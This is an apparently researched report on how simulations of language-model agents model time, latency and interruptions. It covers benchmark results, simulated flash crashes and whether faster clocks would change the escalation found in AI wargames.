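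To allow interruptions, the program can number each agent's decisions and discard any that are no longer current. *Simthesizer* (2026), a simulator of the computer systems that run language models, can similarly invalidate an operation's scheduled end and set a new one when conditions change. But once an agent has sent an order, it can stop the order only by sending a cancellation, which may arrive too late.

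The designer also has to decide what happens to B's unfinished reasoning. If B writes at a steady speed, it has written 60% of its answer after 6 of the 10 seconds. The table assumes that B starts again, but the program could keep the 60% already written if the model accepts new input while it writes.

The simulation also needs a rule for ordering events scheduled for the same time. ABIDES measures time in nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so ties are rare. *CTMSTOU driven markets* (2022), which builds on ABIDES, explains that tied events run in the order in which they entered the queue. If a designer sets all delays in whole seconds, ties become common, and the same agent may go first every time. Adding a small random delay to each message prevents this.

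### How long a decision takes

A designer can set the simulated time of a decision in three main ways:

| Method | Realism | Reproducibility | Dependence on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real elapsed time | High if the servers resemble those of the real agents | Low | High |
| Number of tokens × a fixed time per token | Long reasoning takes longer, but queues and network delays don't count | High if the program saves the replies | None once the designer has set the rate |
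| Random draw from measured delays | Delays vary realistically, but longer reasoning takes no extra time | High if the program saves the replies and the random seed | Only through the original measurements |

Real elapsed time is the hardest to control. *ROAR*, the shooting-game benchmark, gave every agent a separate account so that usage limits wouldn't slow it down. It still warns that network conditions and server load make the delays of commercial models hard to reproduce. If the agents share one local server, adding agents can slow all of them down. A researcher could then mistake the effects of an overloaded server for an effect of group size.

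The token method ignores input tokens, so it suits long replies better than short ones. In Generative Agents, the average model call has 643 input tokens and only 22 output tokens, according to Xie and colleagues.

Drawing delays at random matters most in close races. *ROAR* measured a median delay of 1.46 seconds for GPT-5.4 and 1.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If a simulation always used these medians, GPT-5.4 would win every race between them. But 10% of GPT-5.4's delays exceed 1.95 seconds, and 10% of Haiku's exceed 2.35. If the delays are independent and follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve stretched toward long delays), GPT-5.4 wins only about 80% of the time.

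A simulation can also combine the token and random methods. A decision could take 1 second for the network and reading the input, plus 0.02 seconds per output token, plus a random delay of up to 1 second. A 400-token reply would then take 9 to 10 seconds.

None of these formulas includes the slowdown that can occur when many agents use the same service at once. If a price fall prompts thousands of agents to call one company's servers, all of them may wait longer for a response. To simulate this, the program has to reschedule unfinished decisions when the load changes, as *Simthesizer* does for operations on a busy network.

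Byrd and colleagues give each agent its own random number generator to keep its draws reproducible. If all agents shared one, an extra draw by one agent would change the other agents' delays, and a comparison between two versions of that agent would mix the effect of their differences with chance.

### Engines that leave the timing to the designer

Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for simulations with language models, uses a Game Master to determine what happens in the world. The Game Master can combine fixed rules with a language model. The library offers three engines. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) recommends the simultaneous engine for markets where everyone submits orders at the same time, the sequential engine for conversations, and the asynchronous engine for settings like social media. The simultaneous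 engine fits a batch auction but not a continuous stock exchange.

Concordia lets any amount of time pass between steps, so a designer who wants realistic delays has to choose them. The Game Master's own generation time should usually not count as simulated time, because the Game Master represents the world, and the time a model takes to describe rain shouldn't delay when the rain starts.

*ODD+LLM* (2026) is a proposed reporting standard for social simulations. Under it, researchers would state how long each step lasts, who acts when, and in what order, using Concordia's three terms. This would make studies easier to compare. But a simulation whose agents decide instantly and one whose agents need a minute could both count as asynchronous, so researchers should also report how they model latency.

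*Scalable, Rule-Based, Parallel Discrete Event Based Agentic AI Simulations* (Barai, Eidenbenz and Santhi, 2025) connects small language models to Simian, an event-driven engine that spreads the work over many processors. One processor may then handle an event scheduled for 12:05 before another has handled a related event scheduled for 12:04, so a later event could affect an earlier one. Conservative methods prevent such errors by making processors wait. Optimistic methods let processors continue and repair errors afterward, which takes a lot of computation with language models because the program may have to generate replies again.

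In one published example, five robots with different speeds try to meet. A rule-based program calculates the best meeting point, and a language model chooses each robot's next step. The code makes every reply take effect one unit of simulated time later, however long the model took. An event-driven engine therefore doesn't guarantee asynchronous timing, because it produces simultaneous turns if all agents start together and have the same delay.

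### What happened in *ROAR* when the clock ran

*ROAR* uses a running clock instead of an event queue. The game keeps the latest observation ready for each agent. When an agent finishes a decision, it leaves its action for the game to collect at the next step and starts its next decision from the latest observation. While an agent is deciding, new observations can't interrupt it, and its character does nothing.

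The researchers compared turns with steps of 250 and 40 milliseconds. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1 in games with four agents.

| Model | Median delay (seconds) | Cooperation: turns / 250 / 40 | Competition: turns / 250 / 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.24 | 0.78 / 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.82 / 0.68 / 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 | 0.31 / 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.54 / 0.36 / 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.86 | 0.05 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.18 / 0.21 / 0.21 |
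| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.11 / 0.12 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.10 / 0.11 |

Gemini lost almost all of its score in cooperation but stayed ahead in competition, where its opponents were also slow or weak. Its shooting accuracy fell from 82% in turn-based play to 23% with 40-millisecond steps, probably because targets had often moved by the time it fired.

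These scores partly reflect how long each action lasts. An action applies for only one step, and then the character stands still until the next decision. Gemini therefore acts in about one of every 13 steps when steps last 250 milliseconds, but in only one of every 81 when they last 40 milliseconds. Shorter steps let a slow agent do less, even though its information is no older. An event-driven design can avoid this by giving each action its own duration, such as "walk forward for two seconds".

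A separate test varied only how long the program delayed the decisions of Qwen-3.5 27B, which played with 250-millisecond steps. The model's average score fell from 0.33 with no added delay to 0.29 with 0.25 seconds, 0.18 with one second and 0.12 with three seconds. This is good evidence that delay causes the losses, though the test doesn't separate the effect of acting on older information from the effect of acting less often.

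Timing made much less difference in two other four-agent games. Switching Gemini from turns to 40-millisecond steps lowered its success rate from 45% to 40% in a building game and left it at 55% in a cooking game. In *ROAR*'s cooperative game, Gemini's success rate fell from 70% to 5%. Asynchronous timing is worth the trouble mainly when the world changes in ways that matter while an agent thinks.

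A running clock also limits the number of agents, because the computer has to finish each step in time. On the researchers' workstation, the game could reliably keep up with 40-millisecond steps for 16 agents that received text data, but for only 8 that received images with depth information. An event-driven simulation can take as long as it needs to process each event.

### Observations that arrive during an action

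The Engagement Process, Li and colleagues' formalism that separates actions from observations, can describe interruption precisely. At each tick t, the world has a state sₜ, the agent starts a set of actions Aₜ, and a set of observations Yₜ arrives. The next state depends on sₜ and Aₜ, while Yₜ depends only on sₜ. The state includes unfinished actions, so the world can keep changing when the agent starts no new ones.

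Li and colleagues tested this with an assistant that writes a long document while emails with deadlines arrive. Generating text uses up simulated time. They compared three ways for the assistant to notice emails, and the table shows results averaged over their two versions of the task.

| When the assistant notices emails | Emails past their deadline | Average delay before the first response |
|---|---|---|
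| After finishing a part of the document | 53.3% | 12.7 |
| At fixed intervals | 43.5% | 10.7 |
| As soon as they arrive | 31.0% | 6.9 |

The assistant's document scores barely differed between methods. But every method used the same prepared text for the document, so an interruption could delay the assistant but couldn't disrupt its reasoning. Models can handle new information badly when it arrives while they are reasoning, so the real benefit may be smaller.

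In another test, an agent tutored a student while several dishes cooked. It succeeded with 93.6% of the most urgent dishes when signals from the kitchen could interrupt it, and 74.5% when it noticed the signals only between tutoring problems. A fixed rule that responded to urgent signals before the model saw them succeeded with 91.3%. A simple rule can therefore provide most of the benefit of interruption, at least when the right response is obvious.

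Training on a running clock also helped in a simpler test. Li and colleagues trained a simple learning program to choose how long to think before each task. When thinking took no time during training, the program chose the slowest option in about 94% of tests and missed 79% of its deadlines once thinking did take time. A program trained on a running clock missed none.

### Running out of order without changing the result

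The AI Metropolis engine lets distant residents of a simulated town run several steps apart to save wall-clock time, but it keeps the simulation's simultaneous turns.

Xie and colleagues found that Generative Agents spends about 95% of its running time waiting for language models. When all 25 residents must finish a step before any can start the next, fewer than two model calls are in progress at a time on average. Yet a resident's next action depends on less than one other resident on average.

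Suppose resident A is about to start step 10, but resident B, nine squares away, is still on step 7. B can come at most three squares closer before it reaches step 10, so it will stay outside A's four-square view. A can go ahead because waiting would not change what it sees. If B were eight squares away or closer, the engine would make A wait, to leave a safety margin.

Because the simulated result stays the same, faster software alone can't reveal the races that ten-second turns hide.

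An event-driven simulation can save time in a similar way. If every decision takes at least 4 simulated seconds and two agents start deciding less than 4 seconds apart, neither decision can affect what the other agent saw when it started. The program can therefore generate both replies at once. If a later event interrupts one of them, the program discards part of that reply.

### Fitting activation times to data

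Latency determines how long a decision takes, but the designer must also choose when it starts. Miao, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), using two collections of real emails, one from 149 people at the energy company Enron and one from 1,104 people in an internet standards organization. Whenever an agent became active, it could reply to an email, write a new one or do nothing.

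They fitted the activation times with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. For one agent, the rate of activation at time t is:

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σₖ αβe^(−β(t − tₖ))

Here μ(t) is the agent's usual rate at that hour of the week, and the tₖ are the times of its earlier events. Each event triggers an average of α further events, and β sets how quickly this effect fades. For example, an agent with a usual rate of 0.1 events per hour, α = 0.5 and β = 2 per hour has a rate of 1.1 right after an isolated event and about 0.24 an hour later.

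Miao and colleagues compared this with three simpler schedules. The table shows how far the simulated emails differed from the real ones on four measures, where lower is better.

| When agents become active | Daily rhythm | Drop at weekends | Number of contacts | Share of two-way links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every three hours | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| When the model says it will next check its mail | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
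| At hours drawn from past activity | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Fitted Hawkes process | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The last two columns show that timing also changed who wrote to whom. Agents that had to check their mail every three hours wrote too many messages, which distorted the whole network.

But a Hawkes process with no language model matched the Enron data even better on daily rhythm (0.08) and weekends (0.02), so the realistic rhythm didn't come from the language models. The combined system did better on some short sequences of emails, so the language models seem to help more with responses than with timing. The combined system also needed 10% of the people to send their real emails, because without those emails the agents gradually stopped initiating conversations.

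*Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* reports a similar effect for volunteers in Shenzhen. Its measure of burstiness is −1 for perfectly regular activity, 0 for activity at random moments and close to 1 for extreme bursts. The median was −0.14 for agents on a regular schedule, about 0.37 for agents with timing fitted to data and about 0.65 for real volunteers whose activity was bursty. Even with fitted timing, the simulation was too regular.

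Fitting agents' timing to data creates a problem for research on crashes. In a Hawkes process, α determines how much further activity each event triggers, much like g in the minimal model of a flash crash. If a designer fits α to data from real crashes, the simulation will produce bursts of trading even if the agents ignore each other. To test whether language models create a feedback loop, the designer should fit the agents' schedules to data from ordinary days and let any further reactions come from what the agents see.

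### What a simulated flash crash needs

The ingredients of a flash crash imply seven requirements:

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time finer than the shortest feedback loop | Several rounds of reactions merge into one | Accurate data on short delays |
| Varied latencies | Agents sell in a narrower period than they really would | More model calls for fast agents |
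| A world that changes during thought | Agents never act on old prices | Rules for orders that arrive too late |
| Interruption | Agents finish decisions that news has made pointless | Discarded text and repeated calls |
| Automatic rules beside the models | The fastest traders, stop-loss orders and trading halts are missing | Realistic settings for each rule |
| Enough agents and runs | Crashes don't start, or chance hides how often they do | Most of the model calls |
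| Event logs that the program can replay | Researchers can't tell which sale triggered which | Storage |

If two automatic traders each react in 10 milliseconds and each message between them takes 1 millisecond, a full loop takes 22 milliseconds. A simulation that advances in one-second steps would combine about 45 of these loops into a single step. An event queue can handle such short times, but its timing is only as realistic as the delays the designer enters.

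Varied latencies matter even among slow agents. In the market experiment, giving agents different decision cycles prevented most crashes after the false headline. Lawson and Park's results also suggest that designers should avoid having every agent act exactly once per period.

Rule-based traders need no model calls, and they can outperform language models when time is short. In *ROAR*, a rule-based bot averaged 0.31 across the four types of game when agents took turns, compared with 0.39 for Qwen-3.5 27B. With 40-millisecond steps, the bot scored 0.34 and Qwen 0.20. Xu and colleagues built a market in ABIDES with five types of rule-based traders, in which market makers have the shortest delays. Language-model agents could join such a market as a slower group.

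Model calls add up quickly. Suppose 400 language-model agents trade for one simulated hour. If they all decide every 240 seconds, each makes 15 decisions, or 6,000 in total. If the designer varies their speeds so that 200 agents decide every 240 seconds, 150 every 60 seconds and 50 every 10 seconds, the total rises to 30,000.

| Design | Model calls |
|---|---|
| One run, all agents on a 240-second cycle | 6,000 |
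| One run with varied cycles (3,000 + 9,000 + 18,000) | 30,000 |
| The same, with a second call for one in five decisions because of interruptions | 36,000 |
| 30 such runs | 1,080,000 |
| 90 such runs under each of two conditions | 6,480,000 |

The 50 fastest agents account for 60% of the decisions. One run needs 90 calls per agent per simulated hour. This is close to the average of 94.5 in *Generative Agents*, where 25 residents need about 56,700 calls per simulated day. If each call has 2,122 input tokens, the average in *ROAR*, the whole experiment processes about 14 billion.

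The number of runs needed depends on the question. If a market doesn't crash in any of 30 runs, its true crash rate could still be almost 10%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between crash rates of 13% and 30% requires about 90 runs under each condition. Adding agents to a run doesn't replace doing more runs, because agents in the same market affect each other.

A designer can reduce the cost by using live models only for the ten minutes after the shock, which cuts the total to 1,080,000 calls. Rules or a table of measured answers can control the agents the rest of the time. The computers don't have to keep up with simulated time. At 36,000 calls per simulated hour, keeping up would require ten calls per second. At two calls per second, each simulated hour takes five real hours, but the result is the same.

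The log should record each event's time and the event that caused it, along with the model's input, reply and latency. Researchers can then follow a chain of sales and estimate how many further sales each sale triggered. At about four characters per token, the inputs take up roughly 0.3 gigabytes per run, or 55 gigabytes for all 180 runs.

With the saved replies, the program can repeat a run exactly without calling the models again. It can also change one thing, such as one agent's latency, and reuse each reply as long as the model's input stays the same. Once an agent sees a different price, the program has to call the model again. In a market where all agents watch the same price, it could soon have to do this for every agent.

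## Would faster clocks change what escalation wargames find?

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Paul Scharre compared automated weapons with automated traders and warned of a "flash war", a conflict that machines escalate faster than people can control. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, points out that stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have no such safeguard.

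The argument that turn-based wargames miss this danger has four premises:

1. States let automated systems carry out some military responses.
2. These systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.
3. Their reactions can turn a small clash into a large one.
4. Turns hide this process.

The first three are common in writing about military AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares feedback loops between weapons systems to flash crashes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law draws the same parallel and adds that responses that each seem rational can be catastrophic together. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), escalation could emerge from automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, even if no machine decides to start a war.

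These works offer little evidence about speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites Rivera and colleagues' wargame, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses it as a case study. But each turn in that game lasts a day, so a nation gains nothing by reacting within seconds.

### A wargame with thinking machines

The best-known game about machine speed comes from the US research organization RAND, whose *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) imagines a future conflict in East Asia. China is the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and everyone has autonomous systems. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the main moves:

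1. Japan and the United States held naval exercises with their ships' missile defenses on fully autonomous settings. China only watched.
2. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
3. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
4. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths.
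5. China fired missiles at the Japanese and US fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead author Yuna Wong said that the machines escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage.

However, the moves the article describes suggest other causes of escalation. The Americans didn't understand the one-ship blockade, and attacking uncrewed vehicles seemed less serious than attacking people. None of the moves depended on machines trading actions within seconds. The game is therefore better evidence that machines can confuse people about a rival's intentions than that speed causes escalation. It was also a single exploratory game, and other players might have acted differently.

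### Which decisions machines make

States already automate some responses to attacks. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre said that countries have had automated air and missile defenses since at least the 1980s. Once the crew of a US warship activates the automatic mode, the system can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. Cyber defense is similar, because a person would often respond too late.

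The pressure to delegate more comes partly from rivals. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made worse decisions but made them faster. Pressure also comes from the risk of jamming. The Belfer Center published a case for weapons that can complete missions without human control when an enemy jams communications. The piece also describes Replicator, a US program launched in 2023 to deploy thousands of autonomous systems.

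One objection is that people still make the most dangerous decisions. US policy requires human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Scharre notes that the United States and China agreed on this principle during the Biden administration. France and the United Kingdom have made similar statements. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis.

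This answers the fear of a fully automated nuclear war, but the argument about turns applies even if militaries delegate only lower-level decisions to automated systems. If automated fleets fight for ten minutes, leaders may face a war that none of them chose, even though they still control every nuclear weapon.

Even with humans in control, leaders warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether to launch their own before losing them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race could further shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. Johnson argued in 2020 that even AI tools that only advise leaders would be destabilizing, because they would replace human critical thinking and empathy.

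### Where speed matters

Machines decide quickly, but many weapons take a long time to arrive. Scharre says that missiles might take 20 minutes to reach their targets, a missile exchange several hours, and a ground invasion days or longer. A conflict in cyberspace could unfold in minutes.

Suppose people need five minutes to decide on a response and machines need one second. If missiles take 20 minutes to land and each side waits for the impact before deciding, automation shortens a round from 25 minutes to about 20. If each side uses cyberattacks that take effect in one second, automation shortens a round from about five minutes to two seconds. A flash war is therefore most plausible where actions take effect almost immediately, as in cyberattacks or fights between drones that are already close together. It could also happen with missiles if each side's machines responded to a launch instead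 of waiting for the impact.

Such fighting is still mostly a forecast. Scharre expects automation to take over much sooner in cyberspace than elsewhere, and thinks large-scale warfare too fast for people to manage may be 30 or 40 years away. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he again says the change will probably take decades.

Language models may be among the slower participants in a conflict. The models that Pan and colleagues tested took between a quarter of a second and 19 seconds to respond. If two automated defenses exchange actions every second, advice from the slowest model arrives 19 exchanges late. A wargame between only language models would therefore leave out the fastest exchanges, whatever clock it used. To include them, the designer has to add rule-based weapons, just as a simulated market needs rule-based traders.

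### Escalation without a shared price

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible escalation loop between militaries. Leaders show toughness by programming red lines into their drones. When one side crosses a line, the other side's automatic response crosses a deeper one, and so on until the war is global. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a minor crisis could bypass the usual escalation ladder.

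The comparison with markets is weak in one respect, because a crisis has no equivalent of a shared price that every trader can read and each sale changes. States see only part of what their rivals do and can disagree about what it means, as they did over the one-ship blockade.

But two rivals can form a loop without a shared number, because each can respond directly to the other. The loop's growth depends on how strongly they respond, which plays the same role as g in the minimal model of a flash crash. Suppose the first attack uses 10 drones and each side answers every attack with 1.2 times as many. The tenth answer then uses about 62 drones, whether it comes after ten minutes or ten days. Speed is dangerous because it gives leaders less time to order a weaker response or call the other side.

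Nobody can halt both armies the way an exchange can halt all traders, but each side can restrain its own systems. If one side answers each attack with 1.2 times as many drones as were sent against it and the other with 0.6 times as many, the number falls by 28% every two responses and the fight dies out. This may help explain why players in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution concluded, according to Breaking Defense, that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused to follow them.

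### When fast retaliation keeps the peace

Speed can also discourage attacks. Friedman and Oprea (2012) studied this in *A Continuous Dilemma* with student volunteers who played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time, with a new partner each time. If both players cooperated for the full period, each earned 10 points. A player who defected against a cooperator earned points at a rate of 14 or 18 per period, while the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected, each earned points at a rate of 4 or 8 per period.

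The researchers varied only how often the players could change the choice that counted:

- In continuous time, players could switch whenever they liked and saw each other's switches almost instantly.
- With eight turns, they learned the other's choice only at the end of each 7.5-second turn.
- With one turn, only their final choice counted.

The table shows how much of the time both players cooperated, using the median for the later periods, when behavior had settled.

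| Points for defecting alone / both defecting | Continuous time | Eight turns | One turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All periods | 89% | 25% | 0% |

Cooperation lasted in continuous time because defectors gained so little before the other player responded. Compared with continued cooperation, a defector with the payoffs in the second row gains 8 points per minute until the partner retaliates, then loses 6 per minute. In continuous time, players typically retaliated after 0.62 seconds, so a defector gained less than a tenth of a point. With eight turns, the defector gained a full point. If the partner retaliates for the rest of the period, defecting raises a player's score only in the last 1.4 seconds in continuous time, but in the last two turns, or 15 seconds, in the eight-turn version.

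Making peace also carried little risk, since a player who stopped defecting could lose points only for a moment before the other followed or the player switched back. Most pairs that didn't cooperate at first were cooperating within three seconds. When a player broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds, the pair eventually resumed it in 85% of cases.

Friedman and Oprea also derived a formula for the median share of time that both players cooperate:

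c = 1 − √2 × xτ / (10 − y)

Here x is the payoff for defecting alone, y is the payoff when both defect, and τ is the reaction time as a share of the period. With x = 18 and y = 4, the formula predicts 93% cooperation with 60 turns, 72% with 15 and 47% with 8. With 4 turns it gives a negative value, which means no cooperation. In tests with 2 to 60 turns, the measured rates followed the predictions closely. With one-second turns, cooperation came close to the level in continuous time.

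This is the clearest evidence that turns can change whether people cooperate, and in this experiment long turns made conflict more likely. Huberman and Glance's simulation had the opposite result, but its players only copied successful neighbors, while the students could anticipate retaliation. The students' experiment doesn't fully isolate speed, because shorter turns also gave them more decisions.

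Fast retaliation works less well if an action can't be undone. A student who defected could return to cooperation a second later, but a navy can't bring back a lost submarine and its crew. In the worst case, a first strike leaves the rival unable to retaliate, however fast its machines are, so each side has a reason to strike first. Friedman and Oprea didn't test irreversible actions, but they suggest studying actions that lock players in for a while.

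Retaliation also depends on reliable information. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five US nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would use so few, and ground radar detected nothing, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. A system programmed to retaliate immediately could have started a nuclear war.

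*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) gives the example of a naval blockade that automatically attacks any foreign vessel that comes too close. Sacks judges the blockade most stable when the weapons behave predictably and the rival knows what they will do. If either condition fails, the rival's vessels may come too close by mistake or because the rival expects no response. States have reasons to keep secret how such weapons work, so they may have trouble meeting both conditions.

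### What turn-based games can already show

Escalation clearly still occurs in wargames that use turns. In 95% of Payne's turn-based games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. A running clock could hardly raise that share, though it might shorten the time between the first clash and the first use of a nuclear weapon.

Turns might even exaggerate escalation. Some of Payne's crises might have ended sooner if leaders could have explained accidents immediately.

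A designer can also make turns short enough to capture the fastest reactions. The fourth premise therefore applies best to games with long turns, such as a day, and is weak as a claim about turns in general.

In 2023, CSIS ran the closest thing to a controlled test of the wider argument. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years of experience in national security responded to a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. CSIS randomly split them into two groups with the same information, except that only one group knew how far the rival had integrated AI. In the first round, the groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference, and more than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and military moves.

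CSIS presents this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, and complains that warnings of flash wars rest on scenarios and illustrative games. The complaint is fair, but the CSIS experiment doesn't test speed either, because it varied what players knew about the rival's AI and not how quickly anyone acted. The rival followed a script that escalated in every round, so the players' choices couldn't start or stop a feedback loop. With about 15 players per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference.

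### One crisis on four clocks

War on the Rocks published a call for researchers to run wargames with AI players many times, as controlled experiments. Researchers could use such an experiment to test the fourth premise directly by running the same crisis on different clocks.

Suppose two rival states each have a leader and a defense commander, all played by the same language model. Rule-based systems handle anything that needs a response within seconds. In every game, each commander makes 60 decisions and each leader makes 6, for a total of 132. The model, prompts, forces and possible actions are also the same in every game.

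| Clock | How it works |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns | Each turn lasts one minute |
| Sequential turns | Each agent acts once per minute, in random order |
| Event-driven | Decisions take effect after delays drawn from measured latencies, scaled to average one minute, and urgent news can interrupt them |
| Running clock | Decisions take effect when the model finishes, with simulated time scaled so that a decision takes one minute on average |

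On every clock, leaders decide once every ten minutes on average, weapons and messages take the same simulated time to arrive, and the rule-based systems act the same way within each minute. If an interruption forces an agent to start again, only the completed decision counts toward the total.

A fifth version with ten-minute simultaneous turns would test whether the length of a turn matters more than having turns at all. Each commander would still make 60 decisions, ten per turn, but wouldn't see the rival's responses until the turn ended. The rule-based systems would also act without new information until then.

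The experiment needs two sets of rules for weapons. In one, both sides can always retaliate and most damage is temporary. In the other, a successful first strike destroys the rival's ability to retaliate. If Friedman and Oprea's results carry over to language models, faster feedback should reduce escalation under the first set. It may increase escalation under the second.

Researchers would then compare five outcomes:

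- how often the fighting crosses a chosen threshold, such as the first human deaths
- how many further attacks each attack triggers
- how many decisions the leaders make between the first attack and the threshold
- how many orders to stop arrive too late
- how often the two sides return to peace

The scenario should be one in which about half of the games cross the threshold on the ordinary turn-based clock. If nearly all of them crossed it, there would be almost no room for an increase.

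If turns hide escalation, runs with the event-driven and running clocks should cross the threshold more often than runs with either kind of turn, and after fewer decisions by the leaders. If all the clocks gave nearly the same results under both sets of rules, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Less escalation without turns would be even stronger evidence against it, because turns would then have exaggerated the danger. If only the ten-minute turns gave different results, designers could use shorter turns. If the running clock gave different results from the event-driven one, researchers would have to check whether slow servers or the interruptions were responsible before drawing any conclusion about war.

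Researchers need more games to show that two clocks give similar results than to find a large difference. With 400 games per version, the margin of error for the difference between two rates near 50% is about 7 percentage points. Five versions under two sets of rules would take 4,000 games and 528,000 decisions. That is fewer model calls than Shirani and Bayati used to simulate voters on social media.

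Holding the number of decisions fixed makes the comparison fair, but it prevents the faster agent from acting more often, which is one advantage of speed. A second experiment could let one commander decide ten times as often as the other. If escalation rose only in this experiment, the extra actions would be the cause, and a turn-based game could reproduce the increase by giving the faster side more turns.
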